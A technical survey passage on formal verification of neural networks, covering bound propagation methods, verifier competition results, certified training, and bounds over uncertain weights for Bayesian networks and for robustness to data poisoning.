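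The size of the matrix makes larger networks difficult to handle, since 10,000 neurons give it about 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues estimate that full semidefinite methods are practical only up to roughly 10,000 neurons. Their affine-image propagation, published in November 2026, replaces the eigenvalue condition with a simpler and stricter one that fits into the backward pass. It also tracks how each layer's pre-activations depend on the previous layer, instead of only enclosing them in a box or an upright ellipsoid.

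The gains are large for changes of limited Euclidean length. On one adversarially trained classifier of colour photographs, α-CROWN verified 0.5 percent of the images and β-CROWN verified 12.5 percent with a limit of 150 seconds per image. Affine-image propagation verified 39.5 percent without branching and 49 percent with it. Successful attacks showed that no method could verify more than 63.5 percent. The comparison somewhat favours affine-image propagation, because the older methods are designed mainly for separate limits on each pixel.

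### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT, which combines zonotopes with branch and bound, came third. In 2026, second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and PyRAT was third again.

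The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The table shows a selection, with average time limits per problem.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
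| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The collision-avoidance networks are the same 45 that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. A tool's score on a benchmark is relative to the best tool's score, so a tool can score 100 without solving every problem. The problems are also not typical of everyday use. For CIFAR-100, the organisers removed images that plain CROWN could verify, leaving only the harder ones.

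One entry, SuperSimple, shows how far bound propagation can go without branching. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither finds a proof. It came ninth of 13 tools, partly because it attempted every benchmark, while each of the four tools below it skipped some.

Rounding errors complicate the scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it meets the specification exactly when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this environment also rounds its results, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

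Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the inputs. Some VGG16 problems allow changes to all 150,528 input values, while others allow changes to only one pixel, which can leave most neurons stable even in a very large network.

Transformers with many varying inputs remain much harder to verify. To make its vision transformers verifiable, the α,β-CROWN team limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced their usual normalisation with a simpler kind. The verification allows each pixel to change by only 1/255, and the two models classify 60 and 62 percent of unaltered images correctly. A standard "base" vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these models, and large language models have billions.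 No one can yet prove robustness for models of that size when all their inputs are free to vary.

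## Can a network be trained so that its bounds stay tight?

Even the best verifiers fail on many ordinarily trained networks. Certified training instead looks for weights that make even simple bounds tight.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For an image x of class c it equals

log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j(x))),

where j runs over the other classes and m_j is the margin of c over j. For robustness we would like to lower the highest value of this loss anywhere in the ball T around x. That value is as hard to compute as the exact margins, so there are two substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked image, which is never above the worst case. Certified training replaces each margin with its propagated lower bound L_j:

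log(1 + Σ_j exp(−L_j)).

The loss falls as the margins rise, so this value is never below the worst-case loss. IBP computes L_j from the weights using additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so training software can compute its gradient in the usual way.

The example network shows what such training does. If x2 has an adjustable weight w, then z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2. For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2, but the IBP bound is 2 + 2w. Training that lowers the bound therefore pushes w from 1 towards 0. The bound is 2.5 at w = 1/4 and exact at w = 0. But at w = 0 the network computes 2·ReLU(x1) and ignores x2, whereas the original returned |x2| whenever x1 was 0. The bound became tight because training removed the cancellation that the original function relied on.

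### Why the radius grows gradually

With random initial weights, six layers can widen the intervals by a factor of millions. The certified loss is then enormous for every image, and shrinking the weights is an easy way to lower it. Training that starts at the full radius may therefore end with a network that ignores its input and gives all ten classes equal scores, which has a worst-case loss of log 10, about 2.3, at any radius.

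The usual remedy is to start training at radius zero, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under equal conditions. They raised the radius from zero to its target during warm-up, then held it there and cut the learning rate twice. They also used the rescaled initial weights of Shi and colleagues, which stop the intervals from growing with depth at the start of training.

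### What changes inside the network

Tightness is the true radius divided by the interval radius. Mao and colleagues proved that, for networks without activation functions and under some conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation never lowers tightness. In their experiments on small image classifiers, tightness rose with the radius used in training.

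Training for tight bounds did not always improve certified accuracy, the usual measure of success, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. For pixel changes of up to 0.005, it reduced both ordinary and certified accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, it raised certified accuracy but still reduced ordinary accuracy.

Certified training also leaves fewer unstable neurons. Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated their number by feeding 50 noisy copies of each image through the network and recording which neurons switched between on and off. On handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong form of adversarial training.

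Many neurons become stable by staying off, which adds no width to the bounds but also carries no information. More accurate methods do not always keep more neurons on. At a pixel change of 0.1, two methods with higher accuracy than IBP switched off more neurons than IBP did, and they kept more on only at 0.3.

Relaxation errors can be reduced without training on worst-case bounds. Han and Kim combine their linear replacements for ReLUs with adversarial training and an extra loss term. This term pushes the slope of each remaining unstable neuron's upper line towards 0 or 1, the two slopes a stable ReLU can have.

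### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds give a more accurate worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the researchers trained the same small digit classifier with each of five relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, by how much it could certify across many perturbation radii on a normally trained network.

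| Relaxation used in training | Precision score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact affine layers, intervals at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP bounds on hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Over six combinations of dataset and network, IBP lost only once, by 0.7 percentage points.

hBox is never looser than IBP, so it certifies IBP's best network at least as well as IBP does. If training always found the best weights, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. Its worse results must come from the search for weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute them to two properties of the loss.

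One difficulty is that the bound can be discontinuous in the weights. Take a single neuron h = ReLU(x + w) with x in [−1, 1], and let the output be h + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w is zero or negative, CROWN's area rule sets the lower slope to 0, and the bound is exactly 1. When w is positive, the rule sets the slope to 1, and the bound becomes (−1 + w) + 1 = w, so it drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.1, a gradient step to raise the bound increases w, although lowering w to 0 would restore the bound to 1.

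The other property is sensitivity. If we shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Fast-Lin's and CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, because the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of weight-dependent quantities and later layers build further ratios from it. The polynomials' degree can reach 60,000 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

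Fast-Lin is continuous but sensitive, hBox has jumps but low sensitivity, CROWN has jumps and high sensitivity, and IBP has neither problem. This fits the results, but it is weak evidence that jumps and sensitivity cause them, because there are only five relaxations and they differ in many other ways. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly, using IBP alone. When they widened every interval by 1 at both ends before each ReLU, certified accuracy on the digits was 80.0 percent. When they instead let the widening vary between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern with a thousand jumps per unit, the bounds were tighter, but certified accuracy fell to 57.0 percent and varied widely between runs. They also tried to repair the tight relaxations, but none of the altered versions beat IBP. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it looser.

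Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smoothing removes the jumps and flattens shallow local optima. The table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepPoly computes the same bounds as CROWN.

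| Pixel change | IBP | DeepPoly | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxation performed better at both radii, as the explanation predicts, but ordinary IBP training was still best at 8/255. Only the smoothed runs started from adversarially trained networks, so comparisons between smoothed and unsmoothed columns are less reliable than those within each pair.

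The paradox also weakens at small radii without any smoothing. On a five-layer network at radius 2/255, DeepPoly reached 53.2 percent with ordinary gradients, compared with 45.4 percent for IBP. A less computationally demanding form of smoothing raised DeepPoly's result to 54.9 percent. Balauca and colleagues could not test this on the seven-layer network that most comparisons use, because computing DeepPoly's bounds at every training step takes too long.

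### Mixing attacks and bounds

The leading methods for ReLU networks keep IBP but reduce its influence. SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging image. It then propagates a small box around that image, with radius λε instead of ε, shifted where necessary to stay inside the original box. MTL-IBP computes both substitutes for the worst-case loss and takes a weighted average:

(1 − α)·(loss at the attacked image) + α·(loss from IBP bounds).

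In the example network, an attack finds y = 2 and IBP gives a bound of 4. SABR's bound is 2 + 2λ, which rises from 2 to 4 as λ goes from 0 to 1.

In general, neither training loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, because the attack may miss the worst image. This doesn't affect soundness, since a verifier checks the finished network, usually by branch and bound.

The weight on IBP can be tiny. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on a set of small photographs with 200 classes. As α fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

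Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design trained only on attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which pulls the values in the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches the student's class probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the original image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The first four rows come from *CTBENCH* and the others from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

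| Training | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 88.7 | about 0 | 78.7 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

"About 0" means the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma checked 500 images on similar attack-trained networks and certified 1.2 percent of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

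At 2/255, methods that mix attacks with bounds beat IBP by eight to nine points in certified accuracy and by ten or more in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, all the ReLU methods that use bounds lie within about half a point of each other in certified accuracy. Their order at this radius means little, because when De Palma trained CC-Dist six times, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean was half a point either way, and the methods in the table also used different verifiers.

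SortNet does better there with a different architecture, in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this radius.

### What certifiability costs

The same seven-layer network reaches 91.3 percent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Some of the lost accuracy comes from robustness itself and some from requiring that a verifier can prove it. The AD-CERT networks at 8/255 help separate the two. The teacher classified 73.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 42.0 percent under a strong set of attacks. The student scored 53.7 and 36.7 percent, and the verifier certified 35.8 percent. Making the network verifiable thus lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points but accuracy under attack by only about five.

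The student's accuracy under attack is less than one percentage point higher than its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by less than a point. Any larger gain would have to come from training or architecture.

### Are tight interval bounds possible in principle?

Moore's point about equal formulas also applies to whole networks. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, but for x in [−1, 1] IBP returns [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. The larger network

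1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also equals |x| on this range, and IBP returns exactly [0, 1]. It is still loose elsewhere. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], IBP again returns [0, 1], while the true range is [0, 0.5].

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded box and any tolerance above zero, a large enough ReLU network can approximate the function and have interval bounds within that tolerance of the true range on every box inside it. Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to other activation functions in 2022 and, according to Mao and colleagues, studied how hard such networks are to construct.

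The tolerance cannot reach zero for every function. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot be exact for functions that are not invertible at some point, such as |x| at its turning point. Their result on alternating labels, for networks with one hidden layer, is more restrictive because interval analysis fails even when there are gaps between the input regions with different labels.

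The existence theorem rules out one explanation for the loss of accuracy, that networks with tight intervals can only compute simple functions. But the network it describes may be impractically large, and the theorem gives no way to find the weights by training, so it leaves open whether a network of ordinary size could avoid the loss.

### Bounds inside a Bayesian likelihood

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over weights instead of a single trained weight vector. This posterior depends on the likelihood p(y | x, w), the probability of the observed label y given input x and weights w. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood, so the worst-case loss corresponds to a worst-case likelihood, the lowest probability of the observed label anywhere in the ball around x.

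Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, builds this worst case into the likelihood and lets the radius follow a chosen probability distribution. IBP gives a lower bound on the worst-case probability, and Bayes' rule then applies as usual. Weights that fit the data but have loose bounds get less posterior probability, even if their networks are robust. Because only the likelihood changes, the method works with any of the usual ways of approximating a posterior. Wicker tested five of them.

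With the IBP likelihood, certified accuracy was up to 75 percent on handwritten digits with pixel changes of 0.1, and up to 50 percent on CIFAR-10 with changes of 1/255. The largest radius Wicker could verify was roughly double the largest for posteriors inferred with the standard likelihood. Using attacks instead of bounds in the likelihood brought no comparable gain. The digit result is far below the 98 percent that Mao, Balauca and Vechev report for IBP training with fixed weights, though the networks and training methods differ.

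The bound inside the likelihood is guaranteed for only one weight vector at a time. It shifts the posterior towards networks that IBP can certify, but it does not bound P_safe.

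## How are bounds computed when each weight can vary?

To bound P_safe, a method has to cover many networks at once, usually with a weight box, a set in which each weight ranges over its own interval. The method bounds the output for every input in T and every weight vector in the box. If the bounds stay inside the safe set, every network in the box is safe, and the box's posterior probability counts towards P_safe.

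### Products of two unknowns

In a weight box, each pre-activation is

z_i = Σ_j W_ij h_j + b_i,

where both the weights W_ij and the incoming values h_j vary. With names for its six weights, the example network is

y = v1·ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2) + v2·ReLU(c·x1 + d·x2).

Where both neurons are on, the output contains terms such as v1·a·x1, which have degree two in the weights. Each additional layer raises the degree by one. The output is therefore a piecewise polynomial in the weights, whereas with fixed weights it is piecewise linear in the inputs.

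*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) gives a small example, the network ReLU(w2·ReLU(w1·x)) with input x = 1, which is safe if its output is at most 1. When both weights are positive, the output is w1·w2, so the boundary between safe and unsafe weights is the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1.

Many exact verifiers use mixed-integer linear programs, which describe each ReLU by linear constraints and a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Batten and colleagues point out that these programs cannot directly handle products of weight variables. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the products as quadratic constraints instead. The resulting programs are still exact, but they usually need slower solvers.

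### The interval rule

Interval propagation changes only in that each product W·h now requires Moore's full product rule. The product is linear in each factor separately, so its largest and smallest values each lie at one of the four corners of the rectangle of possible (W, h) pairs. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to each term, adds the resulting intervals and the bias interval, and passes the sum through the activation function as before.

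Now let all six weights in the example move by up to 0.1, while both inputs still range over [−1, 1].

- A first-layer product such as a·x1, with a in [0.9, 1.1], lies in [−1.1, 1.1].
- Each pre-activation lies in [−2.2, 2.2] and each hidden value in [0, 2.2].
- An output weight in [0.9, 1.1] turns [0, 2.2] into [0, 2.42], so y lies in [0, 4.84].

The true maximum is much lower. Hidden values are never negative, so both output weights should be 1.1. If both neurons are on, the hidden values add up to

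(a + c)·x1 + (b + d)·x2,

which is at most 2.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. If only one neuron is on, the sum is at most 2.2. The maximum of y is therefore 1.1 · 2.4 = 2.64, compared with 2 for the original weights. The x2 terms used to cancel exactly, but now b and −d can differ by 0.2.

Some networks in this box therefore violate y ≤ 2.5. If every weight can move by up to δ, the maximum y is (1 + δ)(2 + 4δ), so all networks in the box satisfy the limit only for δ up to about 0.079.

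For a whole layer, it is again convenient to work with centres and radii. If W now holds the centres of the weight intervals and R their radii, and the incoming values have centres c and radii r, valid bounds are

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W| r + R(|c| + r).

This form sometimes gives looser bounds than checking all four corners. For example, multiplying [0.9, 1.1] by [0, 2.2] gives [−0.22, 2.42] instead of [0, 2.42]. But the form needs only a few ordinary matrix products. Sosnin and colleagues say such interval products take at most four times the computation of a normal matrix product.

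The term R|c| remains even when the input is a single point, and it grows with the width of the layer. For example, suppose a layer has 512 incoming values that average 0.5, and each weight can move by 0.00625, a tenth of its standard deviation at Kaiming initialisation. A pre-activation can then move by 0.00625 · 256 = 1.6, more than its own standard deviation of about 1.25. The box does contain networks in which every weight has moved in the worst direction, so this is not an error of the interval method. A box that is meant to be safe must therefore be narrow, even if the bounds are exact.

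### McCormick's inequalities

Linear bounds need planes above and below each product. McCormick published a set of four in 1976. Let W lie in [W_L, W_U] and h in [h_L, h_U]. Then

W·h ≥ W_L·h + h_L·W − W_L·h_L,

W·h ≥ W_U·h + h_U·W − W_U·h_U,

W·h ≤ W_U·h + h_L·W − W_U·h_L,

W·h ≤ W_L·h + h_U·W − W_L·h_U.

The first and third are the planes used earlier for attention layers. The second and fourth follow in the same way from (W_U − W)(h_U − h) ≥ 0 and (W − W_L)(h_U − h) ≥ 0.

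To see how loose these planes are, let s and t be the positions of W and h within their intervals, each measured from 0 to 1, and let D be the product of the two widths. After subtracting a linear part that the product and all four planes share, the product is D·s·t. The upper planes are D·s and D·t, and the lower planes are 0 and D·(s + t − 1). With both upper planes, the gap above the product is

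D·(min(s, t) − s·t),

which is largest at s = t = 1/2, where it is D/4. The gap below the product also reaches D/4 there.

A linear program can use all four planes, but LBP must use one above and one below. With the plane D·t alone, the gap is D·t·(1 − s), which reaches D at s = 0, t = 1, so using a single plane can quadruple the worst error. For a first-layer product in the example, the widths are 0.2 and 2, so D is 0.4 and the worst error rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The error is zero if either factor is fixed.

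### A linear bound over inputs and weights

Wicker and colleagues use McCormick's first and third inequalities to build bounds that are linear in the inputs and the weights together. Their method propagates these bounds from the network's input to its output.

1. In the first layer, replace every product of a weight and an input by its upper or lower plane. Each pre-activation then has an upper and a lower linear function of the inputs and the first-layer weights.
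2. Find the largest value of the upper function and the smallest value of the lower one over the input set and the weight box. These are the pre-activation bounds.
3. Use them to choose an upper and a lower line for the activation function, and substitute the linear functions from step 1 into these lines.
4. In the next layer, replace every product W·h by a plane. The plane multiplies h by W_L or W_U, which are ordinary numbers with known signs, so the linear functions for h can be substituted. It also adds h_L·W, a linear term in the new weight.
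5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the output.

The final bound is a linear function with one coefficient for each input and each weight, and its minimum and maximum over the box are easy to compute. The number of coefficients can be large. In a network with 784 inputs and 512 neurons per layer, the function for one second-layer neuron has a coefficient for each of the 401,408 first-layer weights.

Both chosen planes use h_L, the lower end of the incoming value. After a ReLU, h_L is often zero, and the planes reduce to

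W_L·h ≤ W·h ≤ W_U·h.

For each h, these limits are exact at the worst weight. The choice suits inputs centred on zero less well. In the example it gives

a·x1 ≤ 1.1·x1 − a + 1.1,

and the right side reaches 1.3, although the product never exceeds 1.1.

With IBP's pre-activation bounds of [−2.2, 2.2], the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + 1.1, so

y ≤ 1.1·(z1/2 + 1.1 + z2/2 + 1.1) = 0.55·(z1 + z2) + 2.42.

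The planes that Wicker and colleagues chose give z1 + z2 ≤ 3.2 and therefore y ≤ 4.18. Using McCormick's fourth inequality for the three positive first-layer weights lowers the bound on z1 + z2 to 2.6 and the bound on y to 3.85. The choice of plane affects how tight the bounds are, much as the choice of the lower slope did for ReLUs.

Merging the last layer with the specification still helps, but it reduces only the part of the radius that comes from the hidden values. The part from weight uncertainty stays the same because the rows for the two classes contain different weights.

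### Coefficients with an unknown sign

A backward pass usually gives tighter bounds than a forward one, but it uses the sign of each neuron's coefficient to choose between the neuron's upper and lower lines. If the coefficient's interval includes both positive and negative values, neither line gives a valid bound across the whole interval.

Suppose an output weight v lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and its neuron has z in [−2, 2]. Multiplying the upper line by v gives v·(z/2 + 1), which is a valid upper bound on v·ReLU(z) when v is positive. At v = −0.1 and z = 0, however, it gives −0.1, which is below the true product of 0. We
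ights whose intervals contain zero are common in Bayesian networks. An interval that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean contains zero whenever the mean is within two standard deviations of zero.

The extended CROWN algorithm of Sosnin and colleagues keeps every coefficient as an interval and multiplies these intervals by the weight intervals as it works backward to the input. To bound v·ReLU(z), we can choose intervals that cover both positive and negative v. If the lower bound on ReLU has slope 0, a positive v contributes (v/2)·z + v and a negative v contributes nothing. The new coefficient of z therefore lies in [0, 0.15] and the constant in [0, 0.3]. The resulting upper bound is 0.15 · 2 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is exact here.

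At the input, the algorithm has a linear function whose coefficients and constant are intervals, and interval arithmetic gives its largest value. In the example, the backward pass multiplies each output weight by the slope 1/2, which gives [0.45, 0.55]. The coefficient of x1 becomes [0.81, 1.21], the coefficient of x2 becomes [−0.2, 0.2], and the constant is at most 2.42. The bound is

y ≤ 1.21 + 0.2 + 2.42 = 3.83.

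| Upper bound on y in the example | Fixed weights | Weights that can move by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 2.64 |
| IBP | 4 | 4.84 |
| LBP with the planes of Wicker and colleagues | 3 | 4.18 |
| LBP with better planes | 3 | 3.85 |
| Extended CROWN | 3 | 3.83 |

A small dependency problem remains in the last row, because the coefficient of x2 is largest when v2 is 0.9 but the constant is largest when v2 is 1.1. Using the same value of v2 in both places would give a bound of 3.74.

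This effect can make extended CROWN looser than IBP. Let p = x1 − x2 with both inputs fixed at 1, and let the output be w·p with w in [−1, 1]. IBP first computes p = 0, so it gets exactly 0 for the output. A backward pass gives x1 and x2 each a coefficient in [−1, 1] and treats the two coefficients as unrelated, so it returns [−2, 2]. The bounds therefore depend on the order in which a method multiplies interval matrices.

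The extension first appeared in Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. In their experiments, CROWN tended to be tighter for deeper networks, while IBP could be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound for each value. Extended CROWN takes at most four times the computation of ordinary CROWN. Singh and colleagues had used linear bounds with interval coefficients in 2019 to keep their bounds valid despite rounding errors.

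### Hardware faults and rounded weights

Weight boxes are also useful for networks with no posterior. An attacker who can tamper with a computer's memory may change a few stored weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images. Engineers also change weights when they round them to fewer bits to fit a network on a phone. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, look for the largest ε such that changing each weight by up to ε never alters the prediction for a given input.

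If only one layer's weights can change, this is no harder than bounding the effect of input changes. The values h entering that layer are fixed, so its pre-activations are linear in the weights, and the usual backward pass works for the later layers. If Λ holds the coefficients of the layer's pre-activations in the final linear bound, the changes can raise that bound by at most

ε·‖Λ‖_1·‖h‖_1,

where ‖·‖_1 is the sum of absolute values. Since Λ can itself depend on ε through the relaxation, the method searches for the largest ε by repeatedly halving an interval.

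For the example network at the fixed input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the coefficients of z1 and z2 are both 1, so ‖Λ‖_1 = 2, and ‖h‖_1 = 1. If only the first-layer weights change, y can rise to 2 + 2ε, so y ≤ 2.5 holds for ε up to 0.25. If the output weights can change too, the maximum is 2(1 + ε)², and y ≤ 2.5 holds only for ε up to about 0.118. When weights in several layers can change, Weng and colleagues combine their linear bounds with interval propagation.

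An engineer can use a certified ε to decide how coarsely to round the weights. Rounding to a grid with spacing q changes each weight by at most q/2, provided the grid covers the weight's range, so the prediction stays the same if q/2 is at most ε. Weng and colleagues add such a limit to the optimisation that chooses the rounded weights. They report that the resulting networks generalise better than those from methods that ignore weight perturbations. The auto_LiRPA library can also compute bounds of this kind.

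### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the trained network misbehaves. Because retraining on every possible altered dataset is infeasible, Abstract Gradient Training computes a weight box that contains every network the training run could produce. It assumes that the attacker cannot influence the initial weights, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate.

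Training starts from a box of zero width. At each step, the method propagates intervals forward through the network to bound its outputs and then backward to bound the gradient for each training example. If the attacker can alter n examples, the method takes the n largest possible effects on each weight's gradient. It then moves the ends of each weight's interval by the corresponding bounds on the average gradient. After training, the method certifies a test prediction if every network in the box makes the same prediction.

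A model with one weight shows how the box grows. The model predicts w·x, and all four training examples have x = 1 and label 1. Training starts at w = 0 and uses squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker can change one label by up to 0.5. After one step, w lies in [0.175, 0.225], and the method finds exactly this range. After two steps, the true range is [0.315, 0.405], but the method returns [0.305, 0.415].

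The difference arises because the update

w − 0.1·2(w − mean label)

contains w twice. In truth, each step multiplies the existing radius by 0.8 before adding the effect of the altered label. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of w as unrelated and multiplies the radius by 1.2. After 20 steps, the true radius is about 0.12, but the computed one is about 4.7. Sosnin and colleagues likewise find that useful guarantees often require fewer passes through the data, or larger batches, which dilute the effect of the altered examples.

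They also tested how much of this looseness better methods can remove. They trained a linear classifier with ten parameters on 128 examples, one of which could have a flipped label, and bounded every parameter after 14 training steps. Each program in the table covers the entire training run and contains 0/1 choices, such as which label the attacker flips, and products of a label with another quantity.

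| 0/1 choices | Products | Total width of the parameter intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Relaxed | McCormick's planes | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Relaxed | Exact | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Exact | McCormick's planes | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Exact | Exact | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Sosnin and colleagues retrained the classifier with each label flipped in turn and found that every limit in the last row was exact. McCormick's planes added little width in this experiment, while relaxing the 0/1 choices added a lot. The planes could add more width in a deep network, where the products involve weights from several layers.

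Larger models need the interval version. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues took a network that separated normal from abnormal retinal scans and trained its dense layer further to recognise a new type of abnormality. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch were of the new type. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the new ones. The guarantees were much weaker when the attacker could also alter images at test time. Even with no poisoning, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought the certified accuracy below 50 percent.

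On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting tested. It trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among their predictions, so each altered example can influence only one model. It used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, whereas Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds.

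## How does a set of safe weights become a probability?

The posterior probability of a safe weight box counts towards P_safe because of the definition

P_safe = Prob(f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T),

where w is a single draw from the posterior. The inputs have no probabilities, so all the randomness comes from the weights.

Let H be the set of safe weights, those whose network maps every point of T into S. A draw meets the condition in the definition exactly when it lies in H, so the two events have the same probability:

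P_safe = ∫_H p(w | D) dw.

This identity splits the problem into two steps. Bound propagation finds parts of H, and integration computes their posterior probability, called their mass. The mass of any part of H is a lower bound on the mass of H, because leaving out the rest cannot increase the total.

### One draw must serve every input

Suppose a network has a single weight, y = w·x, where w has a standard normal distribution, x ranges over [−1, 1] and outputs up to 1 are safe. For each fixed input, the probability of a safe output is at least 0.841, a minimum reached at x = ±1. But P_safe is only 0.683, because a draw of w is safe for all inputs only if it lies between −1 and 1. Draws above 1 fail at x = 1, and draws below −1 fail at x = −1.

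The two numbers correspond to two kinds of attacker. The first must choose an input before the weights are drawn, and even its best choice fails with probability 0.841. The second sees the drawn weights before choosing an input, and P_safe is the probability that it fails.

In general, P_safe is never more than the smallest pointwise probability. Fix any input x0 in T. Weights that are safe for all of T are also safe for x0, so H is contained in the set of weights that are safe for x0, and

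P_safe ≤ Prob(f^w(x0) ∈ S).

This holds for every x0 in T, so it also holds for the worst one.

The order of the quantifiers also matters when T consists of several separate boxes, as it did for two aircraft collision-avoidance properties that Wicker and colleagues checked in 2020. Different weights may fail on different boxes, so they add up the boxes' failure probabilities rather than taking the lowest P_safe, which is not a valid lower bound for the whole set. If P_safe is at least 0.99 on each of three boxes, it is at least 0.97 on all three together.

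### The box-sampling algorithm

The algorithm from the same paper searches for safe weights as follows.

1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it in which weight j ranges from w′_j − γσ_j to w′_j + γσ_j, where σ_j is the weight's standard deviation and γ is the margin.
3. Propagate T and the weight box through the network together, using IBP or LBP.
4. Keep the box if the output bounds lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.
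5. Repeat this N times, then add up the masses of the boxes that remain.

If the weights are independent and normal with means μ_j, a box with ends l_j and u_j has mass

∏_j ½ [erf((u_j − μ_j)/(σ_j√2)) − erf((l_j − μ_j)/(σ_j√2))],

where erf is the error function. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls inside its interval.

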